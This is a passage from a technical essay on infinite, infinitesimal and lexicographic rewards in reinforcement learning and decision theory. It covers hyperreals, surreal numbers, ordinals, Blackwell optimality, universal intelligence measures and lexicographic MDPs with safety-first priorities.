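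With infinitesimal differences, this can fail. Suppose that an agent must choose between two rooms and then stay there. Room A pays 1 at every step and room B pays 1 + ε. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 10 and 10 + 10ε, so B is better. Suppose also that the algorithm starts with an estimate of 1 for A and 0 for B. After n sweeps, B's estimate minus A's is

10ε(1 − 0.9ⁿ) − 0.9ⁿ.

If ε were 0.001, B would overtake A at sweep 44, and if ε were a millionth, at sweep 110. But for every finite n, 0.9ⁿ is a positive real number, so it exceeds every infinitesimal. If ε is infinitesimal, then, A stays ahead after any finite number of sweeps. If both estimates had started at 0, B would have led from the first sweep, so the outcome depends on the arbitrary choice of initial estimates.

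For Laurent series, we can repair this by defining the limit of a sequence coefficient by coefficient. The real coefficients of both estimates converge to 10, while the ε coefficient stays at 0 for A and converges to 10 for B. The estimates therefore converge to the correct values, 10 for A and 10 + 10ε for B.

However, a program has to stop before it reaches the limit, while the real coefficients are close but still unequal. If it treats real coefficients within 0.001 of each other as tied and then compares the ε coefficients, it picks B from sweep 66 onwards. But if A's real coefficient were slightly larger than B's even in the limit, the same tolerance could let B's infinitesimal advantage outweigh A's real one. Estimating the coefficients from noisy rewards makes ties even harder to recognise. When a state has several actions, the program must also calculate the ε coefficient using only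 the actions that tie on the real coefficient.

Benci and colleagues faced a similar problem in deciding when to stop their iterations. Their program checks every coefficient against a real tolerance, because testing only the smallest coefficient would not guarantee that the larger terms had converged.

Exact arithmetic removes the need for a tolerance if the probabilities and rewards are known. Under a fixed policy, the returns satisfy linear equations. For room B, V = 1 + ε + 0.9V, so V = 10 + 10ε. An algorithm can evaluate a policy exactly, switch to better actions, and repeat until no switch helps. This process ends because an MDP with finitely many states and actions has finitely many policies that choose one action for each state.

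Using ε as the discount factor would also make the errors converge to zero, since εⁿ eventually falls below any given positive Laurent series. But the agent would then value its next reward infinitely less than its current one.

A general hyperreal has no list of coefficients to treat separately. Estimates that keep getting closer to the right value without ever reaching it do not converge to it in the ordinary sense, because for any infinite sequence of positive errors there is a positive hyperreal smaller than all of them.

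### Real rewards with vanishing discounting

Infinite differences in value can arise even when every reward is a real number. Consider three streams of rewards:

- 1 per step
- 5 once, then 1 per step
- nothing for 1,000 steps, then 2 per step

With h = 1 − γ, the first return is 1/h. The second stream pays 4 more at the first step and is otherwise identical, so its return is 1/h + 4. The third return is 2γ¹⁰⁰⁰/(1 − γ), and expanding (1 − h)¹⁰⁰⁰ turns this into

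2/h − 2,000 + 999,000h − …

As γ approaches 1, h approaches 0 and the 1/h term outweighs the rest. The three returns then rank in the same order as Laurent series with h in place of ε, so waiting 1,000 steps is best and the constant stream of 1s is worst. The coefficient of 1/h is the long-run average reward per step. The next coefficient measures one-off gains and losses, such as the extra 4 at the start or the 2,000 missed while waiting.

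With more discounting, the order changes. At γ = 0.99, the returns are 100, 104 and less than 0.01. Waiting is best only when γ exceeds about 0.9993.

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it maximises the discounted return for every discount factor γ sufficiently close to 1. The idea dates to David Blackwell's work in 1962. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* that we can find such a policy by expanding returns as Laurent series and comparing them coefficient by coefficient. They expand in powers of (1 − γ)/γ instead of 1 − γ, which changes the lower coefficients but not the ranking of policies.

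Real numbers are enough for any given MDP with finitely many states and actions. The return from a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the returns from two policies are equal either at every discount factor or at only finitely many. As *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes, the discount factors between 0 and 1 therefore split into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) uses this to define a Blackwell discount factor, above which solving the ordinary discounted problem always gives a Blackwell-optimal policy.

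That discount factor may be extremely close to 1. For MDPs with ten states, rewards of −1, 0 or 1, and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, the bounds that Allamigeon and colleagues prove imply that a discount factor within 5 × 10⁻¹³ of 1 is always enough, and that some of these problems need one within about a billionth of 1. The running time of standard algorithms grows with 1/(1 − γ), so comparing coefficients can be more practical even though a suitable real discount factor exists.

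### The Garden of Eden

Alexander and Pedersen argue that real numbers can also fail to distinguish two agents whose behaviour differs greatly. In their example, an agent lives forever in the Garden of Eden. Its total reward is 1 if it never takes the forbidden action, but drops permanently to 0 if it ever does. At each turn, agent A takes the forbidden action with probability 0.0001% and agent B with probability 99.999%.

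Both agents have an expected total reward of 0, because each sins eventually with probability 1. But A's chance of still being innocent after a million turns is 0.999999 raised to the power of a million, or about 0.37, while B's is 10⁻⁵ raised to the same power, or 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

A hyperreal can represent the whole sequence of these chances instead of only its limit. A's expected reward is then the hyperreal represented by the sequence 0.999999ⁿ, and B's is the one represented by 0.00001ⁿ. Both are positive infinitesimals, and A's is infinitely larger than B's. The choice of ultrafilter does not affect this comparison, since A's chance is higher at every turn. Laurent series in which ε is the hyperreal represented by 1, 1/2, 1/3, … could not represent either value, because both sequences eventually fall below every power of 1/n.

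Alexander and Pedersen turn this into a problem for a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). The measure scores an agent π by its performance across many environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all well-behaved environments μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long, about a millionth.

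Program lengths depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, show how to build machines that give every environment the same complexity as its dual, in which all rewards have the opposite sign. An agent that ignores its rewards behaves identically in an environment and its dual, so its expected rewards in the two are equal and opposite. They cancel, and the agent's intelligence is 0.

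Alexander and Pedersen alter such a machine so that the Garden of Eden has complexity 1 and its dual has complexity 2, while all other pairs still match. A and B ignore their rewards, so every other pair of terms cancels. This leaves V/2 − V/4 = V/4, where V is the agent's expected reward in the Garden. Both agents therefore score 0, even though A does better in the only environment that affects their scores.

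Their proposed replacement is a hyperreal whose nth entry is the same weighted sum, calculated from expected rewards after n turns instead of total expected rewards. To make this work, they consider only environments where these expected rewards always stay between −1 and 1. On the altered machine, A and B now have different infinitesimal scores, and A's is higher. The new score never differs from the old one by more than an infinitesimal, so it can break ties but cannot reverse any real difference in intelligence.

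The tie depends on a machine built to produce it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, had already shown that a suitable machine can bring the score of any policy that a program can carry out arbitrarily close to the maximum, and they call the measure "entirely subjective". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly points out that a suitable machine can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on its performance in any single environment. Alexander and Pedersen conjecture that similar ties occur on more familiar machines, but they cannot exhibit one because the infinite sum is too hard to calculate.

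Even if they are right, the example does not show that agents need infinitesimal rewards. Every reward in the Garden is a real number, and the infinitesimals appear only when we score a run that never ends. We can also rank A above B using only real numbers, by comparing their expected rewards after any fixed number of turns.

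## Surreal numbers and transfinite ordinals as rewards

The theories that Laurent series can't score are easy to score with transfinite ordinals. Each theory xᵢ in the first chain scores i, and the theory above them all scores ω. The next chain scores ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, with ω + ω for the theory above it. The scores never run out, because every set of ordinals has an ordinal above it, and unlike hyperreals, they don't depend on an ultrafilter. But rewards must also add up over time and combine with probabilities, and ordinals are poorly suited to both. The surreal numbers contain the ordinals and have much better arithmetic, but infinite sums of them are hard to define.

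### Ordinal arithmetic

To add two ordinals, we count to the first and then count on from there for the length of the second. Counting one place and then ω more is still an endless count, so 1 + ω = ω. Counting ω places and then one more reaches a new position, so ω + 1 is greater than ω. An agent that receives a reward of 1 and then a reward of ω therefore has a return of ω, but in the opposite order its return is ω + 1. A million rewards of 1 add nothing if a reward of ω comes after them, so the agent should collect the ω first.

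Ordinals also can't be negative, so they can't express penalties. We can't multiply them by probabilities or discount factors either. For example, half of ω would have to give ω when added to itself, but a finite ordinal added to itself is finite, and an infinite one added to itself is at least ω + ω.

The natural sum of ordinals, which Gerhard Hessenberg introduced in 1906, does not depend on the order of its terms, unlike the ordinary sum. We can write any ordinal as a finite sum of decreasing powers of ω with whole-number coefficients, and the natural sum adds these expressions like polynomials. For example, the natural sum of ω + 3 and ω·2 + 5 is ω·3 + 8 in either order. Their ordinary sum in the order given is only ω·3 + 5, because 3 + ω·2 = ω·2. Even with the natural sum, the ordinals include no negative numbers or fractions.

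### Building numbers from left and right sets

John Conway discovered the surreal numbers in the 1970s while studying games such as Go. He built them in stages called days. Each surreal number is written {L | R}, where L and R are sets of numbers from earlier days and every member of L is less than every member of R. It is the simplest number between the two sets, meaning the one created on the earliest day.

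On day 0 there are no earlier numbers, so both sets are empty and the only number is { | } = 0. Day 1 adds 1 = {0 | } and −1 = { | 0}. Day 2 adds 2 = {1 | }, 1/2 = {0 | 1} and their negatives. The finite days produce every fraction whose denominator is a power of two. Day ω, which comes after all of them, adds the remaining real numbers, such as 1/3 and π, and also

ω = {0, 1, 2, 3, … | }

1/ω = {0 | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …}

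The next day adds ω − 1 = {0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω}, which, unlike any ordinal, is less than ω but greater than every whole number.

The left set of x + y contains every sum of a left member of x with y, and every sum of x with a left member of y. The right set is built the same way from right members. For 1 + ω, the only left member of 1 is 0, which gives 0 + ω = ω, and the left members of ω give 1, 2, 3 and so on. The right set is empty, so the sum is the simplest number greater than ω, which is ω + 1. The rule is symmetric in x and y, so adding 1 to ω gives the same result. For ordinals, surreal addition agrees with the natural sum.

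The surreals also allow subtraction, multiplication and division under the usual rules, so −ω and ω/2 can be rewards. They have no highest level either, because for any set S of surreals, the surreal number {S | } is greater than every member of S. Alexander considers them the most promising number system for rewards that might lead to general intelligence. He hesitates to call them practical, because a program would need sophisticated symbolic logic to handle any but the simplest.

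### A surreal version of expected utility

*Surreal Decisions* (Chen and Rubio 2020) proves a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for surreal utilities. An agent's preferences over lotteries can be represented by a surreal-valued expected utility if and only if they satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The first two axioms are unchanged. Independence must also hold for mixtures with infinitesimal probabilities. Continuity still requires that, for any option ranked between two others, some mixture of those two is equally good, but the mixture's probabilities can be any surreal numbers from 0 to 1. The theorem is stated for a finite space of lotteries, which must mean lotteries over finitely many outcomes, since even two lotteries have infinitely many mixtures.

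The proof assigns utilities much as the holiday example did. The best lottery gets 1, the worst gets 0, and every other lottery gets its break-even chance in a gamble between those two. All these utilities lie between 0 and 1, so infinite values appear only if we change the scale.

The agent chooses between a safe outcome worth 10 and an attempt at 11 that might end in disaster. If the disaster is worth −ω, the break-even risk is 1/(ω + 11). The agent therefore refuses the attempt at any positive real risk of disaster, and no real-valued utility could produce this behavior. But it would still accept an infinitesimal risk of 1/ω².

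Chen and Rubio acknowledge this limitation in a note. Their example is Theresa, who thinks Odin is the true god with probability 0.6 and Ra with probability 0.4, and values the afterlife each offers at ω. Following Odin is better by 0.2ω, so no amount of money can make her follow Ra. But if the probabilities differed by only 1/ω, the advantage would be worth 1, and a large enough bribe would make her follow Ra. Valuing each afterlife at ω² would prevent this, but she could then be bribed if the probabilities differed by 1/ω². Surreal utilities can't represent someone who would refuse every bribe no matter how small the difference in probability.

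The axioms also require an agent to rank lotteries with infinitesimal probabilities, which nobody could stage, because an event with such a probability has only an infinitesimal chance of happening in any finite number of trials. To show that such probabilities make sense, Chen and Rubio imagine a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. Someone who gladly accepts a free ticket but would not pay any sum for it seems to give it an infinitesimal chance of winning. This preference is plausible, but it doesn't help a designer measure an agent's other preferences. Hausner's theorem needs only real probabilities, because it drops continuity instead of extending it.

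### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that anyone who gives God's existence a positive probability should live as a Christian, because the possible reward is infinite. In Chen and Rubio's version, a Christian gets salvation if God exists, while a non-Christian gets a reward of 5. Both get 10 if God doesn't exist.

If salvation is worth plain ∞, a 50% chance of it is also worth ∞, so tossing a coin to decide whether to become a Christian is as good as becoming one. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that almost any action leaves some chance of becoming a Christian, so almost all actions have the same infinite expected value.

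With ω in place of ∞, tossing a fair coin is worse than living as a Christian. If the probability that God exists is 0.1, living as a Christian has an expected value of 0.1ω + 9, while the coin toss has an expected value of 0.05ω + 9.25. The coin toss's higher finite part cannot make up for its lower infinite part. The same arithmetic lets a reinforcement-learning agent choose, out of two routes, the one more likely to reach an infinite reward.

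Pascal's conclusion does not follow even with surreal utilities, because there may be other gods. Suppose that Zeus saves his followers and damns everyone else, Athena saves everyone, and Apollo saves atheists and damns everyone else. Let salvation be worth ω, damnation −ω and a life without gods 100. If the probabilities are 0.5 for Zeus, 0.3 for Athena, 0.1 for Apollo and 0.1 for no god, following Zeus is worth 0.7ω + 10 and atheism −0.1ω + 10. If the probabilities are instead 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, following Zeus is worth 0.1ω + 50 and atheism 0.3ω + 50, so atheism is better. Chen and Rubio conclude that the wager still depends on which god the evidence favours.

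The relative sizes of the infinite values matter too. If Apollo's salvation were worth ω² instead of ω, atheism would be best for any positive real probability of Apollo. A designer with only one infinitely bad outcome can assign it either −ω or −√ω, since both outweigh every real reward at any positive real probability. With two such outcomes, the designer must decide whether one is infinitely worse than the other.

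Hájek also objects that ω is a poor value for the greatest possible good, because ω² exceeds it by the same factor that ω exceeds 1. Chen and Rubio reply that only the relations between utilities matter. Assigning 1 to an apple and ω to salvation represents the same preferences as assigning ω to the apple and ω² to salvation, so the existence of a number larger than ω does not imply that anything is better than salvation.

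### Sums without limits

Chen and Rubio limit their theory to finitely many possible states because infinite sums of surreals are hard to define. In ordinary calculus, the sum of an infinite series of positive terms is the least upper bound of its partial sums. But a set of surreals with no greatest member, such as these partial sums, has no least upper bound. If b is above every member of such a set S, then the surreal {S | b} is also above every member of S but less than b. For example, ω is greater than all the whole numbers, but so are the smaller surreals ω − 1, ω/2 and √ω.

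This affects even small sums. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 in each round and ends after each round with probability 1/2. Its expected return is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. The partial sums are all real numbers below 2, so they all differ from 2 by more than 1/ω, and as surreals they don't converge to anything.

As with Laurent-series rewards, we can find the game's value V by solving an equation instead of taking a limit. With a reward of 1 per round, V = 1 + V/2, so V = 2. If the reward is ω instead, V = 2ω. The lack of limits matters more when an agent learns through successive estimates or its environment has infinitely many states.

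The St Petersburg gamble belongs to the second kind. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 2ⁿ if this happens on toss n. The first toss contributes 1/2 × 2 = 1 to the expected value, the second 1/4 × 4 = 1, and so on, for a total of 1 + 1 + 1 + …. It is tempting to call this total ω, but no surreal number can be the value V of the gamble if expected values follow their usual rules. With probability 1/2, the player gets heads at once and wins 2. Otherwise, the player faces the same gamble with every prize doubled, which is worth 2V. So

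V = ½ × 2 + ½ × 2V = 1 + V.

Subtracting V from both sides of V = V + 1 gives 0 = 1. Plain ∞ satisfies the equation because ∞ + 1 = ∞. This same property undermines Pascal's wager but gives the St Petersburg gamble a value. An endless undiscounted reward of 1 per step leads to the same equation, since removing the first reward should lower the total by 1 but leaves an identical stream.

One possible repair is to define a sum as the simplest surreal greater than all its partial sums. This gives ω for 1 + 1 + 1 + … and 2 for the game that ends with probability 1/2. But this definition fails for ordinary discounted returns. A reward of 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.6 should add up to 2.5, but the simplest surreal above all the partial sums is 3.

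*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) instead uses hyperreals and values the St Petersburg gamble at V = log₂ ω, rounded down. V is the number of prizes (2, 4, 8, …) that are no greater than ω, and each adds 1 to the expected value. A chance p of playing the gamble is worth pV. V is infinite but smaller than any positive real multiple of ω, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of ω is better than the gamble. Doubling every prize pushes one of them past ω, so if we still count only prizes up to ω, the doubled gamble is worth 2V − 2. This removes the contradiction, but doubling every prize no longer exactly doubles the value.

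### Surreal integration

Expected values are a kind of integral, so a good theory of surreal integration might solve the problem more generally. Conway and his colleague Simon Norton proposed a definition, but under it, shifting a function sideways could change its integral (Rubinstein-Salzedo and Swaminathan, *Analysis on Surreal Numbers*, 2013). A later definition fixed this but gave e^ω for the integral of eˣ from 0 to ω, instead of the correct e^ω − 1. *Integration on the Surreals* (2015) quotes the mathematician Aaron Siegel, who called the existence of a reasonable definition "perhaps the most important open problem in the theory of surreal numbers".

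Rubinstein-Salzedo and Swaminathan find limits for some sequences that have a term for every ordinal, because the terms of such a sequence can come within any positive surreal distance of a number. An agent that receives its rewards at steps 1, 2, 3 and so on never produces a sequence that long.

In a later paper, also called *Integration on the Surreals*, Costin and Ehrlich (2022) extend most functions that arise in applications from the real numbers to the surreals and define integrals for them. They also show that similar constructions for much broader classes, such as all smooth functions, face obstacles in the foundations of mathematics. Their theory does not cover a gamble with an arbitrary list of prizes such as ω, ω² and ω³.

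Shnitman (2024), in *Applying numerosity to surreal integration*, proposes a different integral, which gives up the rule that multiplying a function by an infinite constant multiplies its integral by the same constant. Expected utility relies on this rule. Without it, multiplying every outcome's value by ω could change which gamble an agent prefers.

### Environments graded by ordinals

Alexander thinks that surreal rewards might also reveal how intelligent an agent is. He begins with the computable ordinals, the ordinals that programs can describe. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) describes them with programs that print other programs. Each program stands for the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs it prints. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, and one that prints only that program stands for 1. A program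 that prints programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on in an endless loop stands for ω, and one that prints only that program stands for ω + 1.

No program can print all the programs that stand for ordinals and no others. Such a program would itself stand for an ordinal, so it would have to print itself. But a program's ordinal must be greater than that of every program it prints, so this program's ordinal would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible.

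In his 2020 paper, Alexander arranges surreal rewards in levels indexed by computable ordinals, and puts an environment at level α if its rewards come from level α. No machine can recognise all the computable ordinals. He therefore tentatively suggests that an agent can comprehend an environment at level α only if it comprehends α.

Alexander takes this as support for the measure of intelligence in his 2019 paper. Suppose we cut a machine off from all input and have it state everything it knows about which programs stand for ordinals. Its intelligence is the smallest ordinal greater than all those it identifies correctly, provided it never states a falsehood. If machine A knows machine B's code and knows that B is truthful, A scores higher, because it can write a program that prints every program B would identify. Alexander uses this to cast doubt on whether machines could keep designing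 more intelligent machines, though he allows that two machines might do so if each wrote part of the code in secret.

The measure depends heavily on what a machine happens to have learned. In one of Alexander's examples, an agent accepts that ε₀ is an ordinal because it trusts its mathematics professor. ε₀ is the smallest ordinal greater than ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. A designer could raise a very simple reasoning program's score above any given computable ordinal just by giving the program one true statement about that ordinal.

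An agent can do well when ε₀ is a reward without understanding ε₀. Suppose the only rewards are 0, 1 and ε₀. With real probabilities and discount factors, every expected return over a finite run has the form aε₀ + b, where a and b are real. The agent should compare a first and then, if the values are equal, compare b. An agent that mistakes ε₀ for ω will make the same choices. In any environment with finitely many rewards, the agent needs at most one real coefficient for each reward.

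Environments with infinitely many levels of reward are harder, but an agent can still find it easier to compare the rewards than to understand the ordinal above them all. A short program can compare any two ordinals below ε₀ by writing them as sums of powers of ω and comparing the largest exponents first. To know that ε₀ is an ordinal, an agent must also know that no sequence of these smaller ordinals decreases forever. Peano arithmetic can't prove this, a result due to the logician Gerhard Gentzen. An agent limited to Peano arithmetic could therefore rank all these rewards without knowing that ε₀ is an ordinal.

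Understanding ε₀ could also help an agent whose rewards are all ordinary real numbers. For example, an environment might display an ordinal below ε₀, replace it with a smaller one at each step, and give a reward of 100 when the ordinal reaches 0. The agent can leave at any time for a reward of 1. Without discounting, it should wait, because a decreasing sequence of ordinals must end. The wait may be far too long for the agent to learn this from experience, but an agent that understood ε₀ would know to stay.

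## Reward vectors compared in order of priority

An agent whose expected returns all have the form aε₀ + b can ignore what ε₀ is and compare the pairs (a, b) lexicographically. More generally, Hausner proved in 1954 that if an agent's preferences satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms except perhaps continuity, we can assign each outcome a list of real numbers so that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the lexicographically larger expected list. If the preferences also satisfy continuity, one number per outcome is enough.

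Reward vectors are also easier to work with than infinite numbers, because we can calculate returns and expected values entry by entry, without choosing an ultrafilter or defining ω times ω.

### From preferences to lists

*Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) proves a general version of the theorem, building on a result from *Ordered vector spaces* (Hausner and Wendel, 1952). The main idea is to treat an improvement, such as getting x instead of y, as a quantity. If x is better than y, independence implies that a 1% chance of x is better than a 1% chance of y when the other 99% is the same in both gambles. We can therefore scale improvements by probabilities and add them together.

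Some improvements may be infinitely larger than others. Getting x instead of y is infinitely more important than getting s instead of t if

px + (1 − p)t is better than py + (1 − p)s

for every probability p above 0. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of the larger improvement then outweighs an almost certain chance of the smaller one. If neither improvement is infinitely more important than the other, they belong to the same level. Each level gets one entry in the list, and the most important level comes first. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* explains the order of priorities by a similar grouping.

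Within a level, break-even chances measure improvements as they did in the holiday example. Suppose a warehouse robot can deliver a parcel quickly, deliver it slowly, break it or injure a worker, and that it accepts no extra risk of injury for any gain with parcels. If it is indifferent between a slow delivery and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of a quick one and a 1/4 chance of a breakage, the outcomes get these lists:

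- quick delivery (0, 1)
- slow delivery (0, 0.75)
- breakage (0, 0)
- injury (−1, 0)

An outcome can also have two nonzero entries. Suppose the robot prefers bruising a worker to any risk of injury above 10%, but prefers any risk below 10% to the bruise. The bruise's first entry must then be −0.1. To find its second entry, we compare two lotteries whose first entries are both −0.05. One gives even chances of a bruise or a breakage. The other gives a 5% chance of injury, a 45% chance of breakage and a 50% chance of slow delivery. If the robot is indifferent between them, their second entries must also be equal. The injury lottery's second entry is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. In the other lottery, the bruise has a 50% chance and breakage adds nothing to the second entry, so the bruise's reward is (−0.1, 0.75).

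As with ordinary utilities, we can change the zero point and unit of each entry without changing the preferences the lists represent. We can also add any multiple of an earlier entry to a later one, because the later entry matters only between lotteries that tie on the earlier one. For example, adding 50 times the first entry to the second changes injury to (−1, −50) and the bruise to (−0.1, −4.25), but not the robot's choices. Together, these changes amount to multiplying every list by a lower-triangular matrix (one with only zeros above its diagonal) whose diagonal entries are positive, then adding a fixed list. These are the only changes that always preserve the preferences and keep the same levels.

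McCarthy and colleagues also drop completeness, the assumption that an agent can compare any two lotteries. An agent that can't compare some pairs needs several lists for each lottery, and it finds x at least as good as y exactly when x is at least as good as y on every list. They suggest that independence, not continuity, is the essence of expected utility.

### Preferences over sequences of events

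Shakerinava and colleagues apply Hausner's theorem to agents that act in steps. The outcomes are finite sequences of events, where an event is what happens in one step. They add an axiom called memorylessness, under which each event either leaves the agent's preferences between possible futures unchanged or makes the agent indifferent between all of them, as an event that ends the run does.

An agent that wants to see each of two towns once may violate this axiom, because after seeing one it prefers to visit the other. It can satisfy the axiom if the description of each event lists the towns the agent has already seen.

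With memorylessness, the utility u of an event e followed by a sequence τ is

u(eτ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ).

Here r(e) is a reward vector, and Γ(e) is either a lower-triangular matrix with positive diagonal entries or, if the event makes all futures equally good, a matrix of zeros. If an event leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, u(eτ) and u(τ) rank all possible futures τ the same way. By the earlier point about equivalent lists, u(eτ) must then equal u(τ) multiplied by a lower-triangular matrix, Γ(e), plus a fixed list, r(e).

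With one entry, Γ(e) is a single number, and the formula gives an ordinary return whose discount factor may depend on the event. With two entries, the formula becomes

u₁(eτ) = r₁ + a·u₁(τ)

u₂(eτ) = r₂ + c·u₁(τ) + b·u₂(τ)

The positive numbers a and b discount the two entries. The number c, which can have either sign, lets the future's first entry affect the second, and entries affect each other only in that direction.

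A stronger axiom, temporal γ-indifference, replaces the matrix with one discount factor γ for all entries. It concerns two lotteries built from an event e and two sequences, τ and σ. In the first lottery, the agent gets e followed by τ with probability 1/(1 + γ), which is about 0.53 when γ = 0.9, and otherwise gets σ without e. In the second, τ and σ swap places. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between the two lotteries for every e, τ and σ.

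### The Safety First axiom

Under the Safety First axiom, an agent prefers every lottery with no risk of one particular disaster to every lottery with some risk of it. Such an agent needs only two entries in its reward vector. The independence axiom extends this preference to pairs of lotteries that both risk the disaster. If one has a 0.1% risk and the other a 0.2% risk, the agent can ignore the 0.1% chance of disaster they share. Only the first lottery is safe once that chance is removed, so the agent prefers it.

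Shakerinava and colleagues also assume that the agent's preferences satisfy continuity among safe lotteries and that it is not indifferent between all of them. A safe outcome with an ordinary utility of v then gets (0, v), and the disaster gets (−1, 0). A lottery with a probability d of disaster and an average utility of v otherwise gets

(−d, (1 − d)v).

An option with a 0.1% chance of disaster and a value of 10 otherwise therefore gives (−0.001, 9.99). An option with a 0.2% chance of disaster and a value of 1,000,000 otherwise gives (−0.002, 998,000). The agent chooses the first option because −0.001 is greater than −0.002. The second entries would matter only if the risks were exactly equal, so one objection is that lower priorities will almost never count.

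In a sequence, an event that does not end the run has a reward r and a discount factor γ for the second entry, and the utility becomes

u(eτ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))r + γu₂(τ)).

The model does not discount the first entry, so the disaster is equally bad whenever it occurs. Delaying a certain disaster therefore can't make it preferable to a risk of one now, although it did when the penalty was infinite and discounted.

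The factor 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability that the rest of the run is safe. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 5 and then faces a 10% chance of disaster and a 90% chance of a final reward of 10. The future is worth (−0.1, 9). With γ = 0.9, the whole run is worth

(−0.1, 0.9 × 5 + 0.9 × 9) = (−0.1, 12.6).

We can check this by working through both outcomes. If the agent stays safe, its discounted rewards are 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, and 90% of 14 is 12.6. If a disaster occurs, the run is worth (−1, 0), which excludes the 5 that the agent has already collected.

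In this model, an agent that can no longer avoid the disaster has no preference among the things it might do before then, since every run that includes the disaster is worth (−1, 0). The warehouse robot would have no reason to save any parcels before an inevitable injury. The model also doesn't distinguish between one injury and ten. A designer who cares about these differences can give the outcomes different lists, as with the bruise, but must then give up the simple two-entry model.

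### Policies that are best from every state

An ordinary discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions always has an optimal policy that is stationary (it depends only on the current state) and deterministic (it never chooses at random), and this policy is optimal from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the same is true when rewards are vectors. They call such problems lexicographic MDPs, a name that Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib had already used for a related planning model in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*.

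The proof removes actions one priority at a time. The first entry alone gives an ordinary MDP, so we can find the actions in each state that are optimal for it and delete the rest. All policies that use only the remaining actions tie on the first entry, so its contribution to the second entry is the same for all of them and we can include it in the reward. The second entry then gives another ordinary MDP with fewer actions. After we do this for every entry, the agent can take any remaining action in each state.

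For example, suppose three actions in some state lead to best expected utilities of (−0.001, 3), (−0.001, 7) and (−0.002, 998,000). The third action is eliminated first because its lower first component means it is riskier. The first action is eliminated next because 3 is less than 7, which leaves the second.

The theorem assumes that every diagonal entry of Γ(e) is below 1, so that every priority is discounted. In the Safety First model, the first diagonal entry is 1 until the run ends, so the theorem doesn't cover that model. Its conclusion still holds there if the second entry is below 1.

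Let p(s) be the lowest probability of disaster that the agent can achieve from state s, with p equal to 1 once the disaster has happened. In every state, some action keeps the expected value of p after the next step equal to its current value. If the agent starts from s and takes only such actions, the expected value of p stays at p(s). The probability that the disaster has happened by any given step cannot exceed p(s), because p is 1 after a disaster and never negative. Every policy that uses only these actions therefore achieves the lowest possible risk, and choosing between such policies is an ordinary discounted problem.

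### Caps on expected cost

Another common way to express a safety requirement is a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping an expected cost below a cap. The best policy may have to choose at random. Suppose a delivery robot can take a main road, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, or a side road, with a reward of 4 and no cost. If the cap is 0.5, the robot can't always take the main road, and always taking the side road earns only 4. Tossing a fair coin to choose the road earns an average of 7 and keeps the expected cost at 0.5.

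The best policy can also depend on where the robot starts. Suppose the route to the fork has an unavoidable cost of 0.5 from depot A and no cost from depot B. If the robot starts at A, it has reached the cap by the time it gets to the fork and must take the side road. If it starts at B, it should take the main road half the time. If it is equally likely to start at either depot and the cap applies to the average cost, it should take the main road a quarter of the time. A stationary policy must behave the same way at the fork wherever the robot came from, so no stationary policy is best in all three cases.

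An agent that minimises expected cost first and then maximises reward takes the side road in every case. The cost of reaching the fork doesn't affect which road is better from there.

Bowling and colleagues had already shown that constrained MDPs violate independence as well as continuity, and the two roads illustrate both violations. The side road is better than the main road because the main road exceeds the cap. Replacing each option with an even chance of that option or the side road leaves the side road unchanged but turns the main road into a coin toss between the two roads. The coin toss meets the cap and earns more than the side road, so the preference reverses, which independence forbids.

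Continuity fails because the coin toss is better than the side road, which is better than the main road, but no mixture of the coin toss and the main road is exactly as good as the side road. Any mixture with a positive probability of the main road exceeds the cap, so it is worse than the side road, and the only other mixture is the coin toss itself, which is better.

Lexicographic MDPs violate only the continuity axiom, and Shakerinava and colleagues conclude that the basic properties of optimal policies do not depend on it. This removes one practical reason to insist on real-valued rewards, since a designer can use strict priorities without needing policies that randomise or change with the starting state.

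They also compare methods on a path-planning problem in which the direct route crosses an unsafe region. An agent that gives strict priority to minimising risk goes around the region, while one that adds a finite penalty for risk to the length of the path cuts through it. A cap on risk can lead to either path, depending on how strict it is. A cap of zero keeps the agent out of the region, but if every path carried some risk, no path would satisfy it. An agent with strict priorities would still choose the least risky path.

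### How many entries the lists need

With n outcomes, the lists never need more than n − 1 entries, and they can still be short when there are infinitely many outcomes. *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility* (Nakamura, 2000) gives an example in which someone chooses the gamble with the highest expected amount of money and breaks ties by choosing the smaller variance. The outcomes are all the amounts in some interval, but giving each amount x the pair (x, −x²) represents these preferences. When two gambles have the same average x, the one with the smaller average x² also has the smaller variance.

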